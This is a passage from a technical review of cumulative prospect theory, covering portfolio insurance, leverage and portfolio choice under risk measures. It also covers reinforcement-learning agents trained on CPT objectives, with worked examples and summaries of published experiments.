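| Cash | 4.50 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Stop-loss | 6.22 | 3.90 | 3.18 | 4.65 |
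| Synthetic put | 6.20 | 4.33 | 3.93 | 4.28 |
| CPPI | 5.47 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.54 |
| TIPP | 4.89 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.54 |

Stocks beat every insured strategy when loss aversion was left out, but ranked below all of them when it was included. Under the full formula, stop-loss, the synthetic put and CPPI also beat cash in all four markets, while TIPP always fell short of it.

The ranking was the same on German data from 1980 to 2009, which gave 7,529 overlapping one-year periods. Stocks had a CPT-value of −2.05 and cash had 3.91, while the three successful strategies scored between 4.32 and 4.85. Whether stop-loss's lead over cash was statistically significant depended on the details of the test.

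These investors accept protection that costs them several points of average return, while the agent in the coin example refuses protection that costs nothing on average. They differ mainly because the protected portfolio avoids losses altogether, whereas the coin hedge only replaces a possible loss with a certain one. Incomplete protection appealed much less to the simulated investors. When Dichtl and Drobetz lowered the floor to 90 per cent of the initial investment, all four strategies scored below cash on the German data.

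The insured strategies also keep a small chance of a large gain, which CPT overweights. In the market shown in the table, CPPI's CPT-value equals that of a sure return of about 5.6 per cent, slightly more than its average return. When volatility rises to 30 per cent, CPPI's average return falls to 5.31 per cent, but its CPT-value rises to 5.20, equivalent to a sure return of 6.5 per cent. So an investor who buys this kind of insurance can still prefer a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain.

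The same preference would lead the investor to choose a higher multiple for CPPI. On the German data, raising the multiple from 3 to 10 raised the CPT-value from 3.86 to 5.18. At a multiple of 10, however, a sudden market fall of more than 10 per cent takes the portfolio below its floor, and the German index fell by 12.8 per cent on 16 October 1989. Dichtl and Drobetz therefore advise deciding on the largest tolerable overnight risk before setting the multiple.

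### Backups, checks and shutdowns

An artificial agent can insure itself by paying for a backup, checking its work or stopping early. The conclusions below are inferred from the formula, not from experiments with trained agents. They assume that the agent's reference point is the outcome with no failure and no extra cost, so every other outcome is a loss. The figures would change if the agent's scoring made some outcomes gains.

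Suppose a failure costs 1,000. A backup eliminates the risk, while a check halves the chance of failure. The agent pays for either one even if no failure would have occurred.

| Chance of failure | Protection | Expected saving | Most a CPT agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Backup | 20 | 43 |
| 2% | Check | 10 | 14 |
| 80% | Backup | 800 | 633 |
| 80% | Check | 400 | 263 |

When failure is rare, the agent overpays for both the check and the backup, especially the backup, because cutting the risk from 1 per cent to zero matters more to it than cutting it from 2 per cent to 1. When failure is likely, the agent underpays for both. It would turn down a backup that costs 700 and saves 800 on average, and it undervalues the check even more, paying at most about two thirds of what the check saves.

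This can also affect which risks the agent deals with first. Suppose it can afford only one of two backups. The first would remove a 2 per cent chance of losing 10,000, and the second a 40 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The agent values the first at 427 and the second at 345, so it buys the first, although the second saves twice as much on average. Many safety engineers would agree with that choice, and an agent that minimises CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of cases would make it too. Overpaying for protection against rare disasters wastes resources, but it is a cautious mistake.

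The decision to stop is more worrying. Suppose a robot can abandon its task and take a fixed loss, or continue and risk a failure that loses 1,000. The table shows how high the chance of failure must be before each kind of agent stops.

| Cost of stopping | Risk-neutral agent | CPT agent | Agent minimising CVaR, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 30% | 33% | 15% |
| 700 | 70% | 86% | 35% |

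The CPT robot is as cautious as the one that minimises this version of CVaR when stopping gives up little of what is at stake, but when stopping gives up most of it, the CPT robot carries on at risks that would make even a risk-neutral robot stop. A designer who tested the robot only in the first situation would see a wide safety margin and could easily miss that it disappears in the second.

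## Portfolio choice and leverage

An investor chooses how much of a gamble to take and can borrow to take more, whereas the robot deciding whether to stop could only accept or refuse a gamble. Researchers have worked out the behaviour of a CPT agent more fully in portfolio choice than in any other setting.

### All or nothing

Bernard and Ghossoub (2009), in *Static Portfolio Choice under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, study an investor who divides money between a riskless asset and one risky asset. The reference point is what the investor would have after putting everything in the riskless asset. A gain or loss is therefore the risky asset's excess return, the amount by which it beats or falls short of the riskless return, after any interest on borrowed money.

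Let X be the excess payoff from one unit of the risky asset. Holding θ units multiplies every gain and loss by θ and leaves the decision weights unchanged, so with an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses,

V(θX) = θ^0.88 × V(X).

The size of the holding doesn't affect the sign of its value. If V(X) is negative, any holding is worse than none. If V(X) is positive, the agent always prefers a larger holding, so it borrows without limit. If V(X) is zero, the agent doesn't care how much it holds.

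For example, suppose that each $100 in the risky asset has an even chance of an excess gain of $25 or an excess loss of $10. With the 1992 parameters, the CPT-value is about −0.60 and the agent holds nothing, although the asset earns an average of $7.50 more than the riskless one. If the possible gain is $30, the CPT-value is about 0.64 and the agent always prefers to borrow and invest more. An agent with $100 of its own would rather invest $10,000 than $5,000, despite an even chance of losing ten times its wealth. The agent switches from holding nothing to wanting unlimited leverage when the possible gain passes about $27.40.

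Under cumulative prospect theory, an investor who cannot borrow puts either nothing or everything into the risky asset. Whoever sets the borrowing limit decides how much risk the investor takes, and a small error in estimating the possible gain can move the investor from holding none of the risky asset to holding as much as the limit allows.

The result depends on the reference point. Suppose the agent has $100, the riskless asset pays $4, and the agent counts gains and losses from its initial $100. It would now put about $39 into the asset with the $25 gain, little enough that it would still end up about 10 cents above $100 if the asset did badly. But with the $30 gain it would still borrow without limit, because an extra $4 makes no difference to very large bets. Li, Liu and Shui (2024), in *Portfolio Choice under Loss Aversion*, also find, in a model without probability weighting, that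 the reference point strongly affects what the finite optimum is but, apart from a borderline case, not whether one exists. An investor whose reference point is above the riskless return has to take risks to reach it, and may hold assets whose average return is equal to or even below the riskless return.

### When a finite optimum exists

Very large bets decide whether the problem has a solution, so what matters is how the value function treats very large gains and losses. He and Zhou (2011), in *Portfolio Choice Under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, measure this by the large-loss aversion degree,

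k = lim −v(−x)/v(x) as x goes to infinity,

and show that it is critical to whether a finite optimum exists. In the 1992 value function, k is the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, because the two powers cancel. If losses have the larger exponent, k is infinite, and sufficiently large bets always look bad. If gains have the larger exponent, k is zero, and sufficiently large bets always look good.

When k is finite and positive, the answer depends on the asset. The agent stays out if k is greater than the weighted value of the gains divided by the weighted value of the losses, both calculated without loss aversion. This ratio is 2.08 for the asset with the $25 gain and 2.44 for the one with the $30 gain. The 1992 loss-aversion factor of 2.25 lies between them.

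Greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, meaning any k above 1, therefore doesn't guarantee that an optimal portfolio exists. Li and colleagues show that the k required rises without bound as returns become more skewed or, in complete markets, as the number of possible states grows. They attribute the lack of an optimum to too light a penalty on large losses, not to risk-seeking itself. Because v flattens as losses grow, a loss of 1,000 is only about 437 times as bad as a loss of 1.

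Bernard and Ghossoub's solution for unequal exponents is finite. If gains have exponent α and losses a larger exponent β, then V(θX) = Gθ^α − Lθ^β, where G and L are the weighted values of one unit's gains and losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ* = (αG / βL)^(1/(β − α)).

With the published exponents of 0.89 and 0.92, the outer power is about 33, so slight changes in the asset produce very large changes in the holding. The table shows how many dollars different agents would invest in an asset with even odds of an excess loss of $10 per $100 or a gain, for several sizes of gain. The reference point is the riskless return. Both CPT agents use the 1992 parameters except for the exponents.

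| Possible gain per $100 | CPT, exponents equal | CPT, 0.89 and 0.92 | Minimising CVaR, worst 75 per cent | Minimising entropic risk, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 162 |
| $25 | 0 | 0.30 | no limit | 262 |
| $30 | no limit | 68 | no limit | 275 |
| $35 | no limit | 6,560 | no limit | 278 |
| $40 | no limit | 345,000 | no limit | 277 |

The agent with unequal exponents has a best holding in every row, but this gives an engineer little protection. The holding does not depend on the agent's wealth, so an agent with $100 would still want to invest $345,000. The holding also changes with the unit of account. Bernard and Ghossoub prove that multiplying the payoffs by a constant divides the optimal θ by the same constant. If the agent in the third row counted in cents and kept the factor of 2.25, it would invest 68 cents instead of $68.

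Ingersoll (2011), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory and the Representative Investor*, finds a similar condition for markets with many assets. An investor has "asymptotic risk avoidance" if the value of a very large gain becomes negligible compared with the pain of any proportional loss, which for power functions again means a larger exponent for losses. If the reference point is no higher than the riskless return, such an investor's optimal positions are bounded. But this result can fail if traders can keep creating contracts that split one state of the world into finer ones, for instance by adding a coin toss. The investor then accepts ever larger losses in ever less likely states, and only a fixed maximum loss restores an optimum.

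### The same choice under coherent measures

The CVaR column in the table shows the same all-or-nothing pattern as the CPT agent with equal exponents. A coherent risk measure ρ is positively homogeneous, meaning ρ(θX) = θρ(X), so an agent that minimises ρ holds none of the asset when ρ(X) is positive and borrows without limit to buy it when ρ(X) is negative. The simplest coherent case is a risk-neutral agent, which would borrow without limit to buy an asset with even odds of a $10.01 excess gain or a $10 excess loss. At these odds, the CPT agent would need a much larger gain before buying.

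Investors more often maximise their average return while keeping a risk measure below some limit. Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, show that this problem can also lack a solution. They use the term ρ-arbitrage for a market in which no portfolio is efficient, because the investor can always raise the average return without raising the measured risk. They prove that a positively homogeneous monetary risk measure can rule this out in every market only if it is as conservative as the worst possible loss.

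If returns are normally distributed and one unit has mean excess return μ and standard deviation σ, its CVaR over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases is about 2.34σ − μ. This is negative when the Sharpe ratio μ/σ is above 2.34, and each additional unit then lowers the measured risk. Herdegen and Khan's example has a maximum Sharpe ratio of 2.5, so a CVaR limit at the 2.5 per cent level used in the Basel III banking rules does not constrain the investor. Broad stock markets have much lower ratios, so the problem is more likely to arise with complex contracts or with errors in the estimated returns.

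Skewed assets can defeat the CVaR limit without resembling the smooth, fast-growing fund that an extreme Sharpe ratio usually suggests. Suppose a risky bond earns an excess $3 per $100 in 99 per cent of cases and loses $10 per $100 in the rest. The worst 5 per cent of cases include four times as many gains as losses, so they average a gain of $0.40, which makes the CVaR −0.4. A million-dollar position has a CVaR of −$4,000, so it passes any limit of zero or more, although it has a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000. Both a risk-neutral agent and a CPT agent would buy as much as they could.

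A coherent limit therefore does not always work on a CPT agent. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, prove that a combination of objective and limit works in every arbitrage-free market only if at least one of the two is sensitive to large losses, meaning that scaling up any position that might lose money eventually makes it unacceptable. S-shaped utility without probability weighting lacks this property when the exponents are equal, and so do VaR and CVaR. The entropic risk measure has it, and with b = 0.01, an entropic limit of zero would cap the bond position at about $4,300.

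*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) also identifies positive homogeneity as the problem. It finds that traders who seek risk in the tails choose positions that are arbitrarily bad by the risk manager's standards when their risk limits are positively homogeneous.

Two risk measures that are not coherent limit leverage better. Entropic risk, which is convex but not positively homogeneous, gives a modest holding in every row of the table. Variance grows with the square of the position, so an agent that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return always chooses a finite amount. But that agent can prefer a dominated option, as the controllers at the beginning showed. An engineer who wants to prevent unlimited leverage should look for a penalty that grows faster than the position, which coherence does not provide.

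Entropic risk does not prevent every unlimited position. If one portfolio beats another in every period of a data sample, buying the first and selling the second appears to guarantee a profit. *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) shows that optimising any coherent measure estimated from that sample then has no solution. Optimising entropic risk or CPT value would have no solution either, since both prefer larger sure gains. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the expected return keeps the position finite unless the gain is the same in every period, but only because variance penalises uneven gains as well as losses. Using more data or limiting positions is a better remedy.

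### Which bets the agent enlarges

Incoherence still affects which bets an agent wants to enlarge. An agent that minimises a risk measure satisfying all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms never takes a bet that loses money on average, because the bet's measured risk is at least its expected loss. A CPT agent sometimes borrows without limit to take a bet that loses money on average.

Suppose a $1 stake has a 1 per cent chance of paying back $80 and otherwise pays nothing. The average loss is 20 cents.

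1. The net gain of $79 has a value of about 46.8 and a weight of 0.055, which contributes 2.58.
2. The loss of $1 has a value of −2.25 and a weight of 0.945, which contributes −2.13.
3. The CPT-value is about 0.46, equivalent to a sure gain of 41 cents.

The agent values a $10,000 stake as highly as a sure gain of about $4,100, so it prefers that stake to any smaller one, even though the agent has a 99 per cent chance of losing the whole amount. It would accept such a bet for any prize above about $64. The optimistic half of w+ causes this behaviour, as it did when the agent preferred a single long shot to half shares in two.

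A borrowing limit doesn't restore an optimum if bets at all odds are on offer, because the agent can always find a better bet at longer odds without raising its stake. A fair $1 bet with a tiny chance p of winning pays about $1/p, so its gain contributes roughly p^0.61 × (1/p)^0.88, or p^(−0.27), to the bet's CPT-value. This grows without bound as p shrinks. The CPT-value of a fair $1 bet is about 1 at odds of one in a hundred and about 39 at one in a million. The evidence for the weighting curve is weakest at such long odds, but an agent that maximises the formula would follow the curve anyway.

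Ingersoll warns of the opposite danger, that agents may take small, frequent gains in exchange for rare, enormous losses. When probabilities are undistorted and losses are uncapped, an optimal portfolio in a complete market has a loss in at most one state, because the convex value function makes one large loss less painful than several smaller ones. Ingersoll expects such investors to sell many deep out-of-the-money puts, which are contracts that insure the buyer against a market crash.

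The 1992 weights mostly remove this danger. Consider a fair bet with a 99.9 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $999. Its CPT-value is about 0.02 without weighting, so the agent would take it on any scale, but about −7.3 with weighting. In most cases, the weights also make the agent dislike concentrating its losses into rarer, larger ones. It prefers half the chance of a loss twice as large only if the original chance was above about 90 per cent. A designer who dropped the weights to simplify the formula, as many portfolio models do, would therefore turn an agent that buys lottery tickets into one that sells crash insurance.

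### Several peaks

Violating convexity also makes the best portfolio harder to compute. If a risk measure is convex, any portfolio that small adjustments cannot improve is the best available. Minimising CVaR on a data sample reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly and exactly. CPT-value is neither concave nor convex in the amount invested, as He and Zhou show, so a search can stop at a portfolio that is better than its neighbours but not the best.

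*Portfolio Optimization with Cumulative Prospect Theory Utility via Convex Optimization* (Luxenberg, Schiele and Boyd, 2024) presents three methods for choosing a portfolio to maximize this utility. All three start from an initial portfolio and improve it in steps.

- Minorization–maximization builds a concave function that touches the CPT-value at the current portfolio and lies below it everywhere else, moves to the peak of that function, and repeats.
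- The convex–concave method freezes the decision weights, replaces the convex part of the value function with a straight-line approximation, solves the resulting concave problem nearby, and then updates the weights.
- Projected gradient ascent follows the slope of the CPT-value and moves back to the nearest permitted portfolio whenever it leaves the permitted set.

The tests used 600 monthly returns from July 1972 to June 2022. The value function is exponential and levels off for both gains and losses, and the portfolios in the examples held no short positions, so unlimited leverage could not arise.

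With only US stocks, government bonds and Treasury bills, they could check every combination on a fine grid. The best portfolio had 14 per cent in stocks, 30 per cent in bonds and 56 per cent in bills, with a CPT-value of 0.0334. A second peak, with 37 per cent in stocks and 63 per cent in bonds, had a value of 0.0332. They chose parameters that make the problem hard, and note that many other reasonable choices give a single peak.

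With 14 assets, non-concavity mostly added computing time. The convex–concave method reached a CPT-value of 0.0403 in 4.1 seconds, and minorization–maximization reached the same value in about 650 seconds. Gradient ascent from 10,000 random starting points found nothing better. The first two methods reached 0.0403 from each of 30 random starting points, while gradient ascent ended as low as 0.0386. A much simpler method came close, reaching 0.0395 in 0.6 seconds. It calculates the portfolios with the best trade-offs between mean and variance, then picks the one with the highest CPT-value.

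An optimiser that stops at the wrong peak therefore loses little CPT-value in these tests. But the portfolios at different peaks can be very different, as the three-asset example shows, and this may matter more to an engineer who needs to predict an agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues find that when the reference point is above the riskless return, a small change in a parameter can make the optimal portfolio jump from one peak to another.

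Luxenberg and colleagues measured diversification by repeating the three-asset optimisation over a moving window of 100 months. The first two methods produced more evenly spread portfolios than the mean-variance shortcut. Removing either loss aversion or probability weighting made those portfolios much more concentrated. *Decision Making under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2022), which uses another algorithm, also finds that removing loss aversion leads to heavy gambling and concentrated portfolios. These findings are compatible with the theorem that a CPT agent must refuse to diversify in some cases. Monthly returns on these assets mix moderate gains and losses, where loss aversion favours spreading risk, and contain few long shots.

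### Evidence from markets

*Prospect theory and asset allocation* (Fortin and Hlouskova, 2022) compares how investors in Europe and the United States would have fared under different objectives. Each investor divided money between a stock index, a ten-year government bond and gold, without short positions or borrowing. Every month the investor chose the portfolio that would have done best over the previous 36 months. The data ran from 1983 to 2020, and the evaluation began in 1986.

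The table shows averages over five degrees of loss aversion for a prospect theory investor with an exponent of 0.5 and a reference return of zero. The mean-variance investor in this study tries to minimize variance.

| Market | Mean return, prospect theory | Mean return, mean-variance | Sharpe ratio, prospect theory | Sharpe ratio, mean-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 7.7% | 6.2% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
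| United States | 9.8% | 7.0% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Across all the variants that Fortin and Hlouskova tried, prospect theory's advantage in mean return was statistically significant in most of the American cases but in only three of the 120 European ones. The mean-variance portfolio had the lowest volatility in both markets. It also had the best CVaR, even though the comparison included portfolios chosen for their CVaR.

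The higher returns are weak evidence in favour of prospect theory as an objective. With a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the American prospect theory investor held 46 per cent in stocks on average and the mean-variance investor 21 per cent, at a time when stocks did well. In Europe, a risk-neutral investor earned 12.9 per cent a year, more than any prospect theory investor. The prospect theory investors also changed their portfolios much more sharply, and tended to hold more stocks after three good years for stocks. The study did not test the whole CPT formula, because Fortin and Hlouskova left out probability weighting. They also banned borrowing, which removed the leverage problem, so the study cannot show how an unconstrained agent would have fared.

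### Evidence from households

Real households make some of the choices a CPT agent would. *Household Portfolio Diversification* (Polkovnichenko, 2005) uses the US Survey of Consumer Finances to document two patterns that are inconsistent with expected utility. Many households own both well-diversified funds and a poorly diversified handful of individual stocks. Some others have substantial savings but own no stocks.

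Polkovnichenko shows that models with rank-dependent weights can reproduce both patterns with plausible parameters. Overweighting a small chance of a very large gain makes a few single stocks attractive, even to someone who keeps most of their money in a fund. Overweighting bad outcomes can keep another household out of the market altogether. But the models show only that such preferences could produce these portfolios. *Probability weighting and household portfolio choice* (2018) describes the earlier empirical literature, including Polkovnichenko's work, as mostly indirect evidence from calibrated models.

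*Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* provides more direct evidence. It measured the weighting curves of several thousand Americans by asking them to choose between gambles, then compared the curves with their investments. On average, people overweighted small probabilities. Those who overweighted them more had less diversified portfolios and lower Sharpe ratios, and were more likely to own lottery-like stocks. They were also less likely to own mutual funds, and more likely either to avoid stocks or to hold individual ones.

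These results support CPT's probability weighting. They don't establish its S-shaped value function or reference point, since rank-dependent utility has neither and predicts the same taste for long shots. Household data can also be explained without unusual risk preferences. People may hold single stocks because they overrate their judgment, know the company or received shares from their employer, and they may stay out of the market because of its costs or because they distrust it. Household data alone cannot separate CPT from these alternatives, because a portfolio shows what a household holds but not its reference point or the probabilities it believed.

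## Reinforcement learning agents trained on cumulative prospect theory objectives

A reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error. Training adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to improve its return (the total of its rewards or costs over an episode).

Researchers have built CPT into this process in two ways. Prashanth and colleagues apply the formula to the outcomes of whole episodes, and so do Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. Ramasubramanian and colleagues apply it at every step. The two kinds of objective can lead to different choices, and they violate the axioms in different places.

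### One evaluation per episode or one per step

An agent that applies CPT at every step works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it replaces all later payoffs with a single number, adds that number to the current payoff and evaluates the sum from a reference point of zero. It doesn't carry forward earlier gains or losses.

Suppose an episode has two steps. In one, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100. In the other, it receives 100 for certain. The table shows what an agent with the 1992 parameters chooses, assuming the per-step agent passes certainty equivalents back to the previous step.

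| Episode | CPT on the whole return | CPT at every step |
|---|---|---|
| The choice alone | gamble | gamble |
| Payment of 100, then the choice | sure loss | gamble |
| The choice, then payment of 100 | sure loss | sure loss |

The whole-return agent compares the same totals in the last two rows, a sure 50 and an even chance of 100, so it prefers the sure option in both. The per-step agent ignores the payment in the second row, where it has already been made, but counts it in the third row, where it is still to come. It therefore violates translation invariance only for payments it still expects. It also has no reason to double its bets after a loss, since it starts each step from zero.

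However, the per-step agent distorts probabilities again at every step. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that loses 1,000 and ends the episode. The overall chance of failure is about 9.5 per cent, so the expected loss is 95. A whole-return agent would give up as much as 129 to remove the risk. A per-step agent would give up as much as 528, because it weights each small chance at more than eight times its actual probability.

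Likely losses have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent chooses 10,000 times between a sure loss of 47 and an independent even chance of losing 100. The per-step agent gambles every time and loses 30,000 more on average than it would by always taking the sure loss. The standard deviation of its total is only 5,000, so it is almost certain to end up worse off. A whole-return agent avoids this mistake because it evaluates the total, and gambling every time almost certainly loses close to 500,000, compared with 470,000 for the sure losses.

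Coherent risk measures also behave differently when an agent applies them at every step instead of to the total. The CPT agent gambles, but an agent that minimised CVaR over the worst half of cases in each round would err towards caution. It would accept a sure loss of 60 per round to avoid the gamble, and over 10,000 rounds it would lose 100,000 more on average than if it had gambled. If it minimised the CVaR of its total loss instead, it would accept a sure loss of at most about 50.4 per round.

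Engineers use the per-step version because it is easier to compute. Unlike the CPT-value of a whole return, it has a form of Bellman equation, a rule that lets ordinary algorithms compute the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that the convergence of their procedure would follow directly if the CPT-value were translation-invariant. Because it is not, they need extra conditions on the value function.

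Their procedure passes back CPT-values instead of certainty equivalents, so a sure loss of 100 looks smaller the further away it is. Loss aversion would have made it look larger with distance. With the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 and no discounting, the same loss would count as 129 at the step where it occurs, 163 one step earlier and 199 the step before that.

### Experiments with whole episodes

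Prashanth and colleagues' algorithm estimates a policy's CPT-value by running a batch of simulations, sorting the results and weighting each one by its rank. To improve the policy, it shifts all the parameters in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two estimates and moves the parameters in the direction with the better one.

One study tested cumulative prospect theory objectives on traffic lights in a simulated road network, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters. It measured gains and losses against the delays on the same path under lights with fixed timing. It trained policies on the average delay, the value function without probability weights, and the full formula. After 200 training iterations, each policy was run in 100 simulations. The full formula produced the highest CPT-values, followed by the value function alone and then the average. Fixed timing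 scored −46.14.

This ranking shows that the algorithm improves the quantity it was designed to improve, but not that travellers were more satisfied, since CPT-value was the only measure and no travellers took part.

The experiment could not have shown a preference for concentrated risk across roads. Its objective is a weighted sum of each path's CPT-value, which does not depend on whether delays on different paths coincide. A sum of each path's CVaR would have the same limitation. The experiment also kept the reference delays fixed, so it did not test a constant shift.

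Lepel and Barakat derive a formula for the direction in which small changes to a policy raise its CPT-value fastest. This lets them train larger policies than Prashanth and colleagues' random shifts allow. Their algorithm also scaled better in simulated grids of up to 9 by 9 cells.

Lepel and Barakat's clearest test of behaviour uses two one-step choices. In the first, the agent can take a sure gain of 2 or an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. In the second, it can take a sure loss of 2 or an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. They compared a CPT agent with an agent that maximised expected reward and with a risk-averse agent that had exponential utility. The CPT agent had a reference point of zero, an exponent of 0.6 and a loss-aversion factor of 2.5.

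| Agent | Choice between gains | Choice between losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | gamble | sure loss |
| Exponential utility | sure gain | sure loss |
| CPT | sure gain | gamble |

The CPT agent chose to gamble on losses even though the gamble averaged −2.5 and the sure loss was −2. This is direct evidence that training can produce the risk-seeking that the formula predicts. But the result depends on the low exponent. With the 1992 parameters, the agent would treat the gamble as equivalent to a sure loss of 2.04, so it would narrowly prefer the sure loss of 2.

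Reversing the signs also differs from adding a constant, because it changed the expected-reward agent's choice, which adding a constant never does. Subtracting 5 from every outcome in the first choice would have given a sure loss of 3 or an even chance of losing 5. The expected-reward agent would then gamble in both versions and the exponential agent in neither. The CPT agent would take the sure gain in the first version and gamble in the second, with either set of parameters. Changing one number in the second choice would therefore have made the experiment a test of translation invariance.

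In another experiment, one cell of a 5 by 5 grid gives a reward of 1,000,000 with a probability of 1 per cent and a penalty of 1,000 otherwise. The CPT agent was more inclined to enter that cell than an agent with exponential utility. However, the gamble is worth 9,010 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would want it too. A reward of 80,000 would have been a better test of overweighting. The gamble would then lose 190 on average, but a CPT agent with the 1992 parameters would still take it, even after counting the 50,000 it gets for reaching the goal.

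Lepel and Barakat also trained agents to trade Bitcoin on prices from 2018 to 2022 and varied the reference point. This comes close to a test of constant shifts, because lowering the reference point has the same effect as adding money to every return. But they report only the CPT-values, which rose when the reference point fell, as the formula predicts even if the agents make exactly the same trades. A record of how often each agent bought, sold or stayed out of the market would have shown whether its behaviour changed. The agents could not choose the size of their positions, so the experiment also provides little evidence about leverage.

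The closest example to hedging is a simulation of a home with solar panels and a battery, where stored electricity protects the household from having to buy at a high price during the night. An agent with pessimistic probability weights tended to keep its battery charged until the end of the day, while one with optimistic weights sold heavily when prices peaked. The pessimistic agent had the mildest bad outcomes, and a risk-neutral agent had the best average. Optimistic weighting can therefore lead a trained agent to give up protection. The simulation isn't a clean test of CPT, though, because the 1992 curves combine optimism and pessimism, and selling at the peak also earns a higher price regardless of how the agent weights probabilities.

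### Policies that randomise or remember

Maximising CPT-value can require an agent to act at random. In Lepel and Barakat's example, one action pays 1 for certain and the other pays 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. The weighting curve gives half of the total weight to the best 10 per cent of outcomes. Always taking the sure payment has a value of 1, and always gambling has a value of 1.08. Gambling a fifth of the time has a value of 1.19, because the prize then has a probability of exactly 10 per cent, which gives it the highest possible ratio of weight to probability. An engineer who saw such an agent behave safely four times could not infer that it would do so the fifth time.

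The best policy may also depend on what the agent has already earned. In another of their examples, the best policy that doesn't use past rewards reaches a CPT-value of about 0.616, while one that uses them reaches 0.625. Tests that start every episode from the same position could therefore miss behaviour that appears only after high or low early rewards.

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) calculates good policies instead of training them. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning environment. If the model's probabilities are known, the paper's algorithm finds the highest possible CPT-value to any chosen precision. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of different outcomes. The paper also proves that policies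 sometimes need to randomise, but that they don't need memory in its main setting, because the agent collects its reward only at the end.

The paper has no experiment, but it works through a choice between two bets. The safe bet has a 95 per cent chance of winning €20. The risky bet has a 51 per cent chance of winning €50 and a 44 per cent chance of losing €5, and otherwise changes nothing. The safe bet pays €19 on average and the risky one €23.30. With the 1992 parameters, the safe bet has a CPT-value of 11.1 and the risky one about 9.5, so an agent maximising CPT-value would choose the safe bet. Brihaye and colleagues give 10.19 for the risky bet, which leads to the same choice.

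If the player can bet twice, maximising the average means taking the risky bet both times, while maximising CPT-value means taking one bet of each kind. If the player must choose both bets in advance, the CPT-value is 21.9 for one of each, 21.8 for two safe bets and 20.5 for two risky bets. With one of each, the safe bet usually covers the possible loss of €5, so the total falls below zero only 2.2 per cent of the time. A player who judged each bet in isolation would choose the safe one twice. A CPT agent can therefore use one position to protect another when this removes a loss, which is consistent with its willingness to pay for hedges that avoid losses altogether.

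### Experiments with every step

Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in a grid. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring cell other than the intended one. Ordinary cells had a cost of 1, and four obstacles in the larger grid had costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The CPT agents were trained on the per-step objective by two methods, CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic, using the 1992 exponents without loss aversion. The baseline was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here minimised the expected discounted cost. The table shows the average number of visits to each obstacle over 100 runs.

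| Cost of the obstacle | Visits with Q-learning | Visits with CPT-SARSA | Visits with CPT-Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 0.01 | 1.87 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CPT does give the agent a reason to stay away from obstacles. In the middle of the grid, a move has about a 3.3 per cent chance of slipping into any particular wrong cell. If that cell is the worst one nearby, the weighting function raises the weight on that outcome to about 10.7 per cent.

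But this can't explain most of the difference. Thirty visits to the lowest-cost obstacle add 300 to the total cost, while 30 visits to an ordinary cell add 30, so a well-trained risk-neutral agent would not behave like the baseline. The Q-learning agent seems to have learned a bad policy. The CPT methods also had an advantage during training, since they sampled the result of each action several times and could continue from the most favourable one. A fair comparison would give the baseline the same samples and check that it had found a policy with a low expected cost.

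The paper's equations also do not match its algorithm. In the equations, the agent averages over the possible next cells before it applies CPT, so no probabilities are left to distort if each cell has a fixed cost. The algorithm instead applies CPT's probability weights to the sampled results. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose one version, and only the algorithm's version overweights the probability of a slip.

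The grid has one agent and one kind of risk, so the agent cannot refuse a hedge or concentrate several risks. It also never crosses between gains and losses, because every step is a loss.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes another variant for repeated games. The agent uses Q-learning to estimate the payoffs of different strategies and applies prospect theory when it chooses between them.

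### The case for CPT agents

Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, make the most explicit safety case for CPT agents. They argue that people handle risk better than standard artificial agents because people pay attention to context and to rare but serious events. An agent with these habits might avoid disasters that an agent trained on average reward would neglect. Markowitz and colleagues acknowledge that human decisions have known flaws, but suggest that imitating them could be a step toward something better.

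A simulated robot was trained to cross a crowd of moving pedestrians. Its neural network was first trained to maximise expected reward. Most of the network was then kept fixed while the final layer was retrained to maximise the CPT-value of whole episodes. The robot lost 0.02 in reward for each time step and gained up to 1 for progress towards its goal. A collision ended the episode, so the robot could gain no further reward.

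A properly configured CPT objective led to bad outcomes less often than maximising expected reward did, and it made the best outcomes only slightly worse. The robot moved slightly more slowly but made progress more reliably. Markowitz and colleagues also trained a robot on CVaR, which is a coherent risk measure. None of the other experiments compared CPT with a coherent measure.

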